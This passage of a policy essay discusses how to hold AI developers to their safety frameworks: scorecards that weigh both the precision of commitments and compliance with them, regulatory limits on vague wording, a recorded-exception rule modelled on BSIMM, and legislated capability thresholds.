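A scorecard that counted only breaches would favor companies with vague commitments. Suppose one company makes ten precise commitments and keeps eight, while another makes two vague ones and keeps both. The second has the higher compliance rate, 100% against 80%, but the first has kept four times as many commitments, and each of them meant more. A scorecard should report both how precise a company's commitments are and how often it keeps them. SaferAI already reports precision, and auditors with inside access could measure compliance.

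Regulators can also limit how vague a framework may be. SB 53 lists subjects that a framework must address, such as the thresholds a company uses to identify catastrophic risk, but a developer could probably cover each of them in general terms. The EU code requires measurable tiers, which are harder to satisfy with vague wording. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors compare a company with industry best practice as well as with its own policies, so that a thin framework would count against it.

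A rule like BSIMM's on exceptions could make precise promises less risky. A company could depart from a condition if a named person approved the exception beforehand, recorded the reason and told the regulator. Penalties would then fall mainly on hidden exceptions. This would have helped with the GPT-4o update, because the company would have recorded the testers' doubts and its decision to overrule them before anything went wrong. Exceptions could become routine, so the regulator would have to track how many each company grants.

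The other solution is for the law to set the conditions, so that a company gains nothing from vague wording. Amodei proposed something like this in the November essay. Ortutay reports that it calls for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, and for blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. A company that has already slowed down has an interest in rules that make its rivals do the same, but this isn't a reason to reject them. The harder problem is choosing thresholds that remain sensible as the technology changes, because a legislature usually needs much longer to revise its rules than the few weeks in which a company can revise its framework.
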